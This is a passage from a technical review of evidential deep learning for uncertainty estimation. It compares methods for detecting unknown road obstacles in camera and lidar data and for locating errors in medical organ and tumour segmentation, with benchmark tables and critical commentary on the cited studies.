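A second benchmark, Fishyscapes, includes a relabelled part of LostAndFound and a set called Static, whose makers inserted objects digitally into Cityscapes images.

LostAndFound comes closest to a real hazard because it was filmed with real cameras on real streets, with real obstacles, though these were staged. RoadAnomaly21 is further from daily driving because its images were selected for their strangeness. Static is the least realistic because its objects are pasted in, and a network trained on such images may learn to recognise the pasting. All these collections contain only scenes chosen for their unknown objects, so they are little help in estimating how often a detector would raise a warning during an hour on an ordinary road.

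Another approach is to leave a labelled class out of training and treat it as unknown during testing. Studies using the KITTI-360 and nuScenes driving datasets do this with classes such as bicycles, buses and construction vehicles. The traffic and sensor data are real, but a commercial driving system would already be trained to recognise these classes.

The studies report the false positive rate at 95% recall and the average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and AP averages it over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AP equal to the share of unknown pixels, which is often far below 1%, so AP is a harder test than AUROC. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.97, precision at 95% recall is below 1%.

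### Changing only the loss

Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty*, argue that squared error pushes a network towards giving all its probability to one class, which leaves little uncertainty for unknown objects. They replace most of the squared error with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. They set the distance between any two classes to 1, so the Wasserstein distance from the network's output to the correct label is 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class.

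The full loss adds a smaller squared-error term for stability, a Dice term that rewards overlap with whole regions, and a KL penalty that starts halfway through training. Training uses no stand-ins for unknown objects.

The Wasserstein term does not remove the incentive to keep adding evidence. In the earlier four-class example with evidence c for the true class, 1 − p_y equals 3/(c + 4). At c = 16 this is still 0.15, compared with 0.043 for the standard loss, so the Wasserstein term gives a stronger incentive to add further evidence. The method may work by raising evidence on familiar pixels rather than by lowering it on unknown ones.

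On LostAndFound, squared error alone gave an average precision of 25.7%, the Wasserstein term alone gave 47.5%, and the two together gave up to 53.2%. The entropy of an ordinary softmax network gave 47.1%. The combination's gain over entropy was larger on RoadAnomaly21, where it reached 54.3% against 30.0%.

A follow-up by the same group, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, varies the order of the distance, an exponent q in its definition. It argues that higher orders emphasise large errors. But with a cost of 1 for every wrong class, the distance reduces to (1 − p_y)^(1/q), so higher orders give large errors less relative weight. The distance at p_y = 0.1 is nine times the distance at p_y = 0.9 for the first order, three times for the second and about twice for the third. The paper gives the training loss only for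 the first order, so the experiments may have used another form for the others.

The best order depended on the network. On DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, the second order gave the highest AP on LostAndFound (62.9%) and RoadAnomaly21 (57.9%), but on RoadObstacle21 it reached at most 18.7%, compared with 30.7% for the first order. On SegFormer, a transformer, the third order was best on all four test sets, with an AP of 64.5% on RoadAnomaly21.

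SegFormer also needed a different evidence function. Its logits mostly ran from −30 to 5, and about 12% of pixels had only negative logits. ReLU turned these logits into zero evidence, which sets u to its maximum of 1 even where the predicted class is right. Switching to softplus fixed this. DeepLabV3+ had logits of up to about 1,500, so the two networks would need different thresholds on u.

The results on DeepLabV3+ were also sensitive to the Dice weight. With the second order, weights of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 gave APs of 47.5%, 62.9% and 27.4% on LostAndFound. The group used 0.75 to compare its method with others, so it had in effect chosen the setting on the test images. Segmentation on Cityscapes also got worse, with mean IoU averaging 56.1% over the second-order settings, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training. On SegFormer, mean IoU fell by only about 3.5 points.

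The group compared the second-order DeepLabV3+ with seven other methods that use no stand-in objects. It had the highest average precision (AP) on RoadAnomaly21, where PGN, a method based on the network's gradients, came second with 42.8%. On LostAndFound, PGN was ahead with 69.3%. On RoadObstacle21, the second-order network had an AP of 7.1%, compared with 28.4% for softmax entropy, although the paper's conclusion describes "particularly clear gains" there.

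### Measuring how familiar the features are

A more direct approach is to make the evidence depend on how common an image's features were in training. Ancha, Osteen and Roy (2024), in *Deep Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation under OOD Obstacles*, do this in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the surroundings of each pixel into a list of features z.
2. A classifier estimates the probability P(k | z) of each class.
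3. A normalizing flow, a network that reversibly maps a simple distribution onto the features, calculates their density p(z).
4. The two results combine into a Dirichlet distribution.

The usual formula for the last step is e_k = N · P(k | z) · p(z), where N is a scaling factor. It links unfamiliar features to low evidence. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) for both a common road surface and an unfamiliar one. If N · p(z) is 98 for the common surface, the total evidence is 98 and u is 0.02. If N · p(z) is 0.5 for the unfamiliar surface, u is 0.8.

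The method still fails if the encoder gives an unknown object the same features as a known one. To make this less likely, Ancha and colleagues also train a decoder to reconstruct the image patch around each pixel from its features, which discourages the encoder from discarding detail. The decoder is needed only for training, so it adds no computation while driving.

The example scenes come from RUGD, an off-road dataset, and from Cityscapes without its bicycles and motorcycles. Uncertainty was high over puddles, buildings and two-wheelers, which the network had not seen in training. It was also high for fallen trees, although the network recognised standing ones. But fences and roadside containers in Cityscapes raised it too. Density measures rarity, so a rare but harmless object can trigger the same warning as an unknown one.

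*Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) adds a related density model to RPL, a strong non-evidential detector. RPL trains an extra branch on Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The density model outputs evidence for "known" and "unknown", and the method uses the spread of the resulting two-class Dirichlet distribution to flag unknown objects.

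The addition changed performance little. AP rose from 92.5% to 93.8% on Fishyscapes Static, from 70.6% to 71.3% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound and from 88.6% to 89.5% on the anomaly images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, but fell from 96.9% to 96.3% on its obstacle images. The false positive rate improved on two of the four sets and worsened on the other two. Most of the performance therefore came from RPL and its stand-in objects.

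### Evidence about what is unknown

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) trains a small evidential classifier with only two classes, "known" and "unknown", instead of looking for low evidence among road classes. The classifier's input comes from DINOv2, a large pre-trained image model that stays unchanged, and the unknown training examples are COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes.

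The warning score is α_unknown / α_known, not u. A pixel with 98 units of evidence for "known" and none for "unknown" scores 1/99, while a pixel with no evidence for either scores 1. An object that resembles neither the road classes nor the pasted objects can therefore still score higher than ordinary road if its pixels have little evidence for either class. An ordinary two-class classifier has no default score for a pixel without evidence and may assign it an extreme probability.

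To measure the benefit of evidential training, Hölle and colleagues also trained the same classifier with ordinary cross-entropy. The evidential version was better on all five test sets, raising average AP from 87.4% to 90.9% and cutting the average false positive rate from 4.4% to 2.5%. The gain was largest on LostAndFound, where AP rose from 73.7% to 80.9% and the false positive rate fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. The boxes and pallets in LostAndFound differ substantially from the pasted COCO objects, so this is good evidence that evidential training helps when the pasted objects are a poor match for the real ones.

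Other methods still scored higher on each test set. The table shows AP in percent and combines the scores collected by Hölle and colleagues with those from the Wasserstein follow-up.

| Test set | Softmax entropy | Wasserstein evidential, no stand-ins | Best non-evidential, no stand-ins | Hölle and colleagues, with stand-ins | Best non-evidential overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 30.0 | 57.9 | 93.4 (Maskomaly) | 94.2 | 96.3 (UNO) |
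| RoadObstacle21 | 28.4 | 7.1 | 88.9 (PixOOD) | 91.1 | 95.1 (RbA) |
| LostAndFound | 47.1 | 62.9 | 85.1 (PixOOD) | 80.9 | 89.3 (NFlowJS) |

The Wasserstein networks look competitive with entropy but perform far worse than Maskomaly and PixOOD, which also use no stand-in objects. Some of that gap comes from differences in the underlying image models. PixOOD uses DINOv2, for example, while the Wasserstein study used a much smaller network.

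Hölle and colleagues report that their evidential method has the lowest average false positive rate among leading methods, but their table appears to contain an error. It lists an average of 3.52% for UNO, whose four individual rates average 2.40%. The evidential method averages 2.83% on the same four test sets, so it was close to the best method in 2025 but not ahead of it. UNO was trained on more data, including a second set of road images, so the comparison does not show which training method is better.

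### The bird's-eye-view benchmark

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on this task, using top-down maps built from the images of several cameras. They compared five ways to estimate uncertainty: softmax entropy, the energy score, an ensemble of three networks, dropout with ten passes, and an evidential network. They tested these with three network designs (Lift-Splat-Shoot, Cross-View Transformer and Simple-BEV) on three datasets (nuScenes, Lyft and scenes from the CARLA simulator).

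Their own evidential method changes training in three ways:

- It averages a focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ ln p, over the Dirichlet distribution, where p is the probability of the true class. With γ = 1, a cell with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1 and one with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.8, so the network concentrates on difficult cells.
- It multiplies the loss for each cell by 1 + ξu, where ξ is a setting and u comes from the previous training step. Cells with little evidence count for more.
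- It trains on stand-in objects and uses a KL penalty to push all evidence on them towards zero.

For nuScenes and Lyft, the stand-ins for unknown objects were bicycles, and the unknown objects in the test were motorcycles. For CARLA, the stand-ins were bears, horses, cows and elephants, and the test objects were deer. The test objects therefore closely resembled the stand-ins.

The table shows AP for unknown objects, in percent, when the networks segment vehicles. Yu and colleagues trained some methods once with an ordinary loss and once with a focal loss, and for these the table shows the better result in each column.

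| Method | Stand-ins | nuScenes, Lift-Splat-Shoot | nuScenes, Cross-View | CARLA, Lift-Splat-Shoot | CARLA, Cross-View |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | no | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Energy | no | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Ensemble | no | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Dropout | no | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Evidential | no | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Energy | yes | 4.7 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
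| Evidential, standard loss | yes | 31.5 | 21.2 | 14.7 | 11.1 |
| Evidential, Yu and colleagues | yes | 33.5 | 26.9 | 20.4 | 23.7 |

Without stand-ins, every method failed, including the evidential one. The ensemble and dropout often assigned less uncertainty to unknown objects than to familiar cells, with AUROCs as low as 0.32, possibly because all the networks or passes treated a motorcycle as background.

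When trained on stand-ins, the evidential networks were clearly the best. Yu and colleagues report that their method improved AP by an average of 4.758 percentage points over the runner-up. The runner-up in their table is always the standard evidential network, so this figure measures the improvement from their new loss and weighting. The lead over the best non-evidential method is much larger, between 12 and 29 points. However, only the energy and evidential methods were trained on stand-ins, so the benchmark does not show how much an ensemble trained on the same examples would have narrowed the gap.

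The results also depended on the choice of stand-ins. In a second nuScenes test, Yu and colleagues used traffic cones, pushable objects and motorcycles as stand-ins and barriers as the unknown class. Their method's AP was 21.5% with Lift-Splat-Shoot and 15.3% with Cross-View Transformer, compared with 33.5% and 26.9% in the main test. Some of the difference may be because barriers are harder to detect. The method still kept most of its advantage over training without stand-ins, which gave an AP of about 0.1%.

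The evidential networks were weaker at finding misclassified cells. On nuScenes with Lift-Splat-Shoot, the AUROC was 0.82 for the standard evidential network without stand-ins, 0.91 for the method of Yu and colleagues, 0.94 for softmax entropy with a focal loss and 0.95 for the ensemble. With Cross-View Transformer, the same methods scored 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.95. AP was between 27% and 34% for all methods on both networks. A vehicle that needs to detect both misclassified cells and unknown objects may do better with softmax entropy for the former and evidence for the latter.

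The evidential method was faster than methods that need repeated passes. With Lift-Splat-Shoot, it took 56 milliseconds per frame, compared with 147 for the ensemble and 457 for dropout. It had no speed advantage over its closest rival, the energy score, which took 54 milliseconds.

### Separating known from unknown in lidar

*Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Mohan, Hindel and colleagues, 2025) introduces ULOPS, an evidential network that labels lidar scans and groups unknown points into objects. It marks a cell as unknown if its uncertainty is more than three standard deviations above the average. It then clusters the marked cells by their features so that adjacent unknown objects remain separate.

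Three additional losses use the labels of stand-in objects to train the model to rank them as more uncertain than known cells. The first pushes all evidence on the stand-ins towards zero. The second equals exp(−Δu / σ), where Δu is the stand-ins' average uncertainty u minus that of known cells, and σ is the standard deviation of u among known cells. With averages of 0.5 and 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the loss is 0.05, and with no gap it is 1. The third samples pairs of one known and one stand-in cell and penalises a pair unless the stand-in's uncertainty is higher by a set margin.

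Mohan and colleagues trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on KITTI-360, which another team recorded in different districts of the same city with the same sensor setup. In an earlier version of this test, some unknown objects belonged to classes already used in training as stand-ins for unknown objects, such as bicycles and traffic signs, so they added a stricter version that excludes those classes. The table shows unknown quality (UQ), roughly the share of unknown objects found multiplied by how well their outlines match, in percent.

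| Method | Stand-ins | Shared classes included | Shared classes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| DUQ | no | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | no | 22.8 | 14.6 |
| Evidential | no | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| OWL | yes | 36.3 | 23.1 |
| ULOPS, all three losses | yes | 38.6 | 35.3 |

DUQ and SNGP estimate uncertainty in a single pass from an input's distance to the training data. OWL, a lidar method, trains on stand-ins for unknown objects and puts them all into one extra "other" class. ULOPS instead trains the network to withhold evidence. When the test excluded classes shared with training, OWL's score fell by more than a third and ULOPS's by less than a tenth. This suggests that training a network to withhold evidence generalises better than training it on an "other" class.

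The evidential network without stand-ins also did well here, unlike in the bird's-eye-view benchmark. The tests differ in sensor, task and score, so the reason is hard to identify. Lidar measures shape directly, which may make an unknown object easier to distinguish from the known classes.

On nuScenes, ULOPS was trained with barriers, traffic cones and trailers as stand-ins for unknown objects. The unknown classes in the test included buses, bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, most of which look quite different from the stand-ins. ULOPS was again the best method compared, with a UQ of 27.3% against 18.9% for OWL, but it found only 31% of the unknown objects. On the stricter KITTI-360 test, it found 45%.

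### From ranking to false alarms

False alarms affect a driver or planner more directly than rankings do. A Cityscapes frame has about 2.1 million pixels. If benchmark false-alarm rates applied to all of them, the Wasserstein network, with a rate of 51.7% on RoadAnomaly21, would wrongly mark about 1.1 million ordinary pixels per frame at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels. The method of Hölle and colleagues would mark about 120,000 at its rate of 5.8%, and about 4,000 at its RoadObstacle21 rate of 0.19%. Real rates may differ, since some benchmarks leave parts of each image out of the scoring.

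A false-positive rate of 0.19% can still produce mostly false warnings when unknown objects are rare. If unknown objects cover 1% of the pixels, 83% of the flagged pixels are correct at that threshold. If they cover 0.01%, only 5% are correct, and on a road with no unknown objects, none are. AP on a benchmark full of obstacles therefore overstates the precision to expect in normal traffic.

The same number of flagged pixels can produce different numbers of alarms. Four thousand pixels could form one patch of about 63 by 63 pixels, which would look like an obstacle, or hundreds of specks that software can filter out. Hölle and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces more fragmented maps than methods that classify whole regions.

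SegmentMeIfYouCan partly addresses this with an F1 score for whole objects, which counts both missed and false ones. On RoadAnomaly21, the Wasserstein network scored 12.4%, the best of the eight methods in its comparison, which means roughly 14 missed or false objects for each one correctly found. Its AP on the same images was much higher, at 57.9%.

UQ, the score used in the lidar tests, gives almost no information about false alarms because it counts the unknown objects that a method finds or misses but not the ones it reports falsely. The three-standard-deviation rule of ULOPS limits false alarms, since it can never flag more than a tenth of the cells if the software applies it to each scan. But it may suppress warnings when a whole scene is unfamiliar. If fog raised the average u to 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold would be 1.15, and the rule would flag nothing because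 u cannot exceed 1.

### Object detectors and the background

Object detectors draw boxes around individual objects instead of labelling every pixel. They score thousands of candidate boxes per image, and most of these contain only road, sky or buildings. The correct answer for a background box is "none of the classes", which is different from "not enough evidence".

To detect unknown objects, *Ev-YOLO*, an evidential version of the YOLOv8 detector, collects evidence for and against each class separately. For a class such as "car", with positive evidence e and negative evidence n, the probability is (e + 1) / (e + n + 2) and the uncertainty is u = 2 / (e + n + 2). A patch of empty road might have no positive and 18 negative units of evidence, which gives a probability of 0.05 and a u of 0.1, so the detector rules out a car with high confidence.

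This separates background from missing evidence, but it may not help with unknown objects. Training treats everything without a label as background, so the detector learns to output evidence against every class for benches, bins and any other unlabelled object in the training images. If it does the same for a mattress, u is low for every class and the detector draws no box. If the mattress produces almost no evidence, say 0.2 for "car" and 0.3 against, the probability is 0.48 and u is 0.8. A detector that keeps every box with a probability above 0.25 would report a car unless it also checked u.

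*Ev-YOLO* also uses evidence to estimate uncertainty in the position of each box. YOLOv8 divides the range of possible distances from a reference point to each edge into 16 bins and predicts a probability for each bin. Ev-YOLO replaces these probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, so each edge has its own uncertainty mass. Most earlier evidential detectors instead predicted box positions with deep evidential regression, which produces no belief masses.

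The uncertainty mass is shared equally among 16 bins, and the predicted distance is the average over all of them, so when evidence is weak the prediction shifts towards the middle. If the bins run from 0 to 15 and the network has 16 units of evidence, all for bin 3, the predicted distance is 5.25. With 144 units it is 3.45. The detector therefore needs a lot of evidence to place an edge precisely. The KL penalty works against building up that evidence, and at full weight it caused training to collapse, so the developers capped its weight for box positions at 0.1.

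They trained Ev-YOLO and ordinary YOLOv8 on KITTI and tested them on KITTI, nuScenes and MUSES, which includes severe weather. The table shows mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, and the AUROC for separating misplaced boxes from well-placed ones by the entropy of the edge distributions. All figures are percentages.

| Test data | mAP, YOLOv8 | mAP, Ev-YOLO | Error AUROC, YOLOv8 | Error AUROC, Ev-YOLO |
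|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 91.0 | 86.3 | 79.1 | 94.4 |
| nuScenes | 17.8 | 17.3 | 88.5 | 97.9 |
| MUSES | 6.1 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 98.2 |

The warnings improved greatly and remained reliable under both shifts. With u instead of entropy, Ev-YOLO's AUROC was 93.1% on KITTI, 93.5% on nuScenes and 95.3% on MUSES, still well above YOLOv8. As noise was added to KITTI images and accuracy fell, uncertainty about box positions rose steadily. Uncertainty about classes, which would have to respond to an unknown object, was less robust to such damage.

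The tests covered only cars and pedestrians, which the detectors had been trained on in KITTI, so they do not measure how Ev-YOLO responds to unknown objects. They also did not compare Ev-YOLO with an ensemble or another uncertainty method. The AUROC of 98% on MUSES describes only the boxes that the detector returned. With an mAP of 6.7%, it probably missed many cars and pedestrians, and a missed object has no uncertainty value to trigger a warning.

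## Segmenting organs and tumours

Medical segmentation software outlines organs and tumours on scans to help doctors with tasks such as planning radiotherapy or checking whether a tumour has grown. A neural network gives each voxel of a CT or MRI scan a class such as "liver" or "background". If the outline is wrong, radiation may hit a healthy organ. An evidential network also produces a map of the evidence behind each label that could help doctors see which parts of the outline to check.

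### Putting evidence on a U-Net

Most medical segmentation networks are based on U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the image in steps to recognise large structures, and its decoder enlarges the result back to full size. Connections between the two carry fine detail across, which keeps edges sharp. The last layer outputs K logits for each voxel, one per class, and an ordinary U-Net passes them through softmax.

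An evidential U-Net replaces the softmax with ReLU or softplus and adds 1 to each output to get the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution for each voxel. The rest of the network can stay the same. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2023) converted five network designs this way in *Towards Reliable Medical Image Segmentation by utilizing Evidential Calibrated Uncertainty* and named the method DEviS.

*Region-Based Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty and Improve Robustness* (Li, Nan and colleagues, 2022) uses α = (e + 1)² instead of α = e + 1, so that the network can reach high Dirichlet parameters more easily. With three units of evidence for "tumour" and none for "background", this lowers the uncertainty u from 0.40 to 0.12, so a threshold on u chosen for one design cannot be reused for the other.

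### Why training adds an overlap loss

Small tumours pose the same problem as pedestrians in road scenes, because missing them adds little to a loss averaged over voxels. A network that confidently labels a whole brain scan of 8.9 million voxels as background, missing a tumour of 4,000 voxels (4 cubic centimetres), has an average squared error of only 0.0009.

The Dice loss measures overlap instead. It equals one minus the Dice score, calculated from probabilities so that the network can learn from it. For the missed tumour, the loss is 1, the worst possible value, however small the tumour is.

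Tan, Wang and Mcbeth (2024), in *Uncertainty-Error correlations in Evidential Deep Learning models for biomedical segmentation*, found that evidential models trained with only the usual squared error and KL penalty often produced much worse outlines than an ordinary U-Net. Adding a Dice term with a small weight to the loss fixed this.

Li and colleagues build the overlap into the evidential loss itself by averaging the Dice loss over the Dirichlet distribution. For each class, with sums over all voxels, this gives approximately

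1 − 2 Σ y·p / Σ (y² + p² + p(1 − p)/(S + 1))

where y is 1 for voxels of that class and 0 for others, and p is the network's probability. The last term in the denominator is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. It shrinks as the strength S grows, so more evidence lowers the loss. Li and colleagues prove that the loss falls whenever the network adds evidence for the correct class. This is good for accuracy, but it also means that no finite amount of evidence is optimal, as with the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues.

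Tests of the new loss used BraTS 2020, a public collection of brain tumour MRI scans, with 74 scans held out. Compared with squared error, the new loss raised the Dice score from 0.783 to 0.791 and cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.038 to 0.017. An ensemble of five softmax networks did better on both, with a Dice score of 0.807 and an ECE of 0.010. Dropout was about as good as the ensemble. The evidential network took 3.4 seconds per scan, compared with 6.9 for the ensemble and 64 for dropout.

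### Does high uncertainty fall on the wrong voxels?

A segmentation model can be well calibrated on average even if its uncertainty is not higher where it makes errors. Tan and colleagues tested directly whether the uncertainty map shows where the errors are, and noted that earlier evidential segmentation studies had not.

They used two MRI datasets from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public benchmark, one of the prostate and one of the left atrium of the heart. On each they trained four versions of a small U-Net that works on two-dimensional slices: an ordinary softmax network, an evidential network, Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes, and an ensemble of five. They held back a fifth of the data for testing. All four outlined the organs about equally well, with Dice scores of 0.80 to 0.81 for the prostate and 0.94 to 0.95 for the left atrium.

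Two of their measures compare uncertainty and errors pixel by pixel. The point-biserial coefficient is the ordinary correlation between a pixel's uncertainty and whether its label is wrong. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the shares of wrong and correct pixels whose uncertainty is below the threshold. Both would be 1 for a map that showed uncertainty at every wrong pixel and nowhere else. The table also shows the negative log-likelihood, which penalises low probabilities for the correct label (lower is better).

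| Measure | Evidential (u) | Softmax entropy | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, correlation | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Prostate, largest gap | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Prostate, negative log-likelihood | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Heart, correlation | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Heart, largest gap | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Heart, negative log-likelihood | 0.0051 | 0.0034 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 |

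Evidential uncertainty is high on misclassified pixels, and it identifies them better than the three alternatives do. It beats entropy by a wide margin, and it beats the ensemble by a small margin on the correlation and a larger one on the gap. However, the ensemble gave the best probabilities for both organs, and the evidential network gave the worst for the heart.

Even a gap of 0.94 leaves many false alarms. For instance, a threshold might catch 97% of wrong pixels and 3% of correct ones. If 400 of a slice's 102,400 pixels are wrong, the map highlights 388 errors and about 3,060 correct pixels, so only one highlighted pixel in nine is an error. A doctor would still have far less to check than the whole slice.

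The comparison may favour the evidential network for two reasons. First, Tan and colleagues trained the softmax network with only a Dice loss, which tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1, so entropy is low even where the network is wrong. The evidential network's loss included a squared-error term and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. A softmax network trained with both Dice and cross-entropy would have been a stronger baseline. Second, Tan and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the ensemble and dropout by the standard deviation of their predictions, which captures disagreement but misses pixels where every prediction is ambiguous.

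Li and colleagues found a much smaller advantage on brain tumours. They scored the overlap between the uncertainty map and the error map from 0 to 1. Their two best evidential networks scored 0.414 and 0.420, against 0.412 for dropout and 0.409 for the ensemble. The two studies suggest that evidential training helps locate errors on familiar scans, but that the size of the gain depends on how well the competing methods were trained and scored.

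### Noise, blur and missing patches

Li and colleagues also degraded their 74 test scans with blur, noise or contrast changes. The table compares their evidential network with the ensemble.

| Test scans | Method | Dice | ECE | Overlap of uncertainty and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ensemble | 0.807 | 0.010 | 0.409 |
| Original | Evidential | 0.791 | 0.017 | 0.414 |
| Blurred | Ensemble | 0.561 | 0.025 | 0.408 |
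| Blurred | Evidential | 0.571 | 0.024 | 0.458 |
| Noisy | Ensemble | 0.751 | 0.024 | 0.407 |
| Noisy | Evidential | 0.769 | 0.022 | 0.447 |
| Changed contrast | Ensemble | 0.702 | 0.035 | 0.388 |
| Changed contrast | Evidential | 0.711 | 0.033 | 0.480 |

On damaged scans, the ensemble lost its lead in accuracy and calibration, and the evidential map located errors better. Some of the rise in the map's overlap score probably comes from the errors being larger, because a large wrong region is easier to overlap than a thin one. It is therefore fairer to compare methods on the same scans, and the evidential network leads that comparison for all three kinds of damage.

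The evidential network also led on a score from *QU-BraTS* (2021), a competition on uncertainty in brain tumour segmentation with 14 teams. The score rises if the Dice score improves when voxels above a series of uncertainty thresholds are removed, and falls if correct voxels are removed, so a network cannot score well by being uncertain about everything. On blurred scans the evidential network scored 0.796 and the ensemble 0.772.

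Li and colleagues calculated uncertainty from entropy, so they tested evidential training but not the uncertainty mass u. They also write that their network was best on every measure after the change in contrast, but *TBraTS* (2022), an earlier evidential network, had a higher Dice score (0.722).

DEviS is the successor to *TBraTS*. Its main addition is a penalty that trains the uncertainty u to be low where the predicted label is right and high where it is wrong. A wrong voxel adds a multiple of −ln u to the loss, and −ln u is 3.0 for a confident error with u = 0.05 but 0.1 for an uncertain one with u = 0.9. A correct voxel adds a multiple of −ln(1 − u), which grows with uncertainty. During training the weight shifts from wrong voxels to correct ones. By the last epoch confident errors have no weight, so the final stage mainly makes the network more certain where it is already right.

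Zou and colleagues tested DEviS on skin photographs, CT scans of the liver and MRI scans of brain tumours. The table compares a U-Net with DEviS to an ensemble of U-Nets, with and without added noise.

| Images | Method | Dice, clean | Dice, noisy | ECE, clean | ECE, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Ensemble | 0.839 | 0.425 | 0.049 | 0.142 |
| Skin | DEviS | 0.868 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.119 |
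| Liver | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.603 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Liver | DEviS | 0.933 | 0.800 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Brain tumour | Ensemble | 0.857 | 0.709 | 0.0091 | 0.0211 |
| Brain tumour | DEviS | 0.850 | 0.718 | 0.0058 | 0.0088 |

DEviS was better calibrated in every row, but noise still more than doubled its ECE on the skin and liver images. Its robustness depended on the underlying network. With nnU-Net instead of U-Net, DEviS had a Dice score of only 0.636 on noisy brain scans and an ECE of 0.0185, much closer to the ensemble's. Zou and colleagues found similar patterns with blur and randomly masked patches, where DEviS slowed the decline in accuracy and calibration for most networks. They did not compare DEviS with temperature scaling.

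The reported speed advantage is hard to interpret. On the brain scans, the ensemble took 1,627 seconds and the U-Net with DEviS took 1.8 seconds, a ratio of about 900. But Zou and colleagues report that the ensemble needs only 5.5 times as many arithmetic operations, so most of the difference must come from something else. The factor of two that Li and colleagues measured is a better guide.

### Combining several scans of one patient

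Patients often have more than one kind of scan. For lymphoma, PET shows metabolic activity and CT shows anatomy. For brain tumours, doctors combine several MRI sequences, which use different settings to bring out different tissues. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes MMEF, a system that runs a separate network on each kind of scan and combines the results with Dempster's rule. MMEF extends the work in *Evidence fusion with contextual discounting for multi-modality medical image segmentation* (2022), which covered only brain MRI.

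MMEF gets its evidence from distances instead of a Dirichlet loss. Training places 10 or 20 reference points, called prototypes, among the voxels' features. Each prototype assigns a voxel some belief mass for each class, which shrinks exponentially as the voxel's features move away from the prototype, and assigns the remaining mass to "unknown". A voxel far from every prototype therefore has almost all its mass on "unknown", which the standard evidential loss does not guarantee. MMEF can still fail if its network gives unfamiliar tissue the same features as familiar tissue.

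MMEF discounts each scan by a learned reliability β for each class before combining them. It replaces the plausibility pl of a class, which is the belief in that class plus the unknown mass, with 1 − β + β·pl. For example, PET might assign a voxel 0.6 to lymphoma, 0.1 to background and 0.3 to unknown, while CT assigns 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The plausibility of lymphoma is then 0.9 from PET and 0.3 from CT, and that of background is 0.4 and 0.9. Without discounting, multiplying the two scans' plausibilities and rescaling gives lymphoma a probability of 0.43, so the network labels the voxel background. If CT has a reliability of only 0.5 for lymphoma, its plausibility for lymphoma rises to 0.65. The combined probability becomes 0.62, and the network labels the voxel lymphoma.

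MMEF learned reliabilities much closer to 1. They were above 0.99 for PET, and for CT they were 0.975 for lymphoma and 0.863 for background. A U-Net had a Dice score of 0.764 with PET alone and 0.544 with CT alone, so the reliabilities are in the right order but hardly reflect how much better PET is. In the example above, a β of 0.975 would raise CT's plausibility for lymphoma only from 0.30 to 0.32.

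On scans of 173 lymphoma patients, MMEF had an ECE of 0.045, compared with 0.056 for an ordinary U-Net, 0.053 for dropout and 0.063 for an ensemble. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.180, roughly half the ensemble's 0.343. Its Dice score (0.811) was within the margin of error of the ensemble's (0.802). On brain tumours, calibration improved less when the underlying network was better. ECE fell from 0.071 to 0.060 with U-Net, but only from 0.053 to 0.051 with nnU-Net, a drop about the size of the standard error. The Dice score still rose from 0.851 to 0.875. Huang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run ensembles on the brain scans.

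The reliabilities stay fixed after training, so MMEF gives a CT scan the same weight whether it is sharp or badly blurred by movement. The conflict-based discounting that Deregnaucourt and colleagues designed for vehicles would respond to a damaged scan, but in PET-CT it could not identify which of the two scans was damaged.

### From a voxel map to one score for a scan

A clinic that wants software to flag doubtful scans needs one number per scan. The average of the uncertainty u over all voxels can fail at this, although it is the obvious choice. In the following example, each scan has one million voxels of one cubic millimetre, and u is 0.02 in all of them except where stated.

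- **Scan A** contains a tumour 40 millimetres across, which the network outlines correctly. Along the edge, about 5,000 voxels have a u of 0.5. The average is 0.0224.
- **Scan B** contains a lesion 10 millimetres across, which the network misses completely. The only trace is a thin shell of 300 voxels with a u of 0.8. The average is 0.0202.
- **Scan C** contains no lesion. The average is 0.0200.

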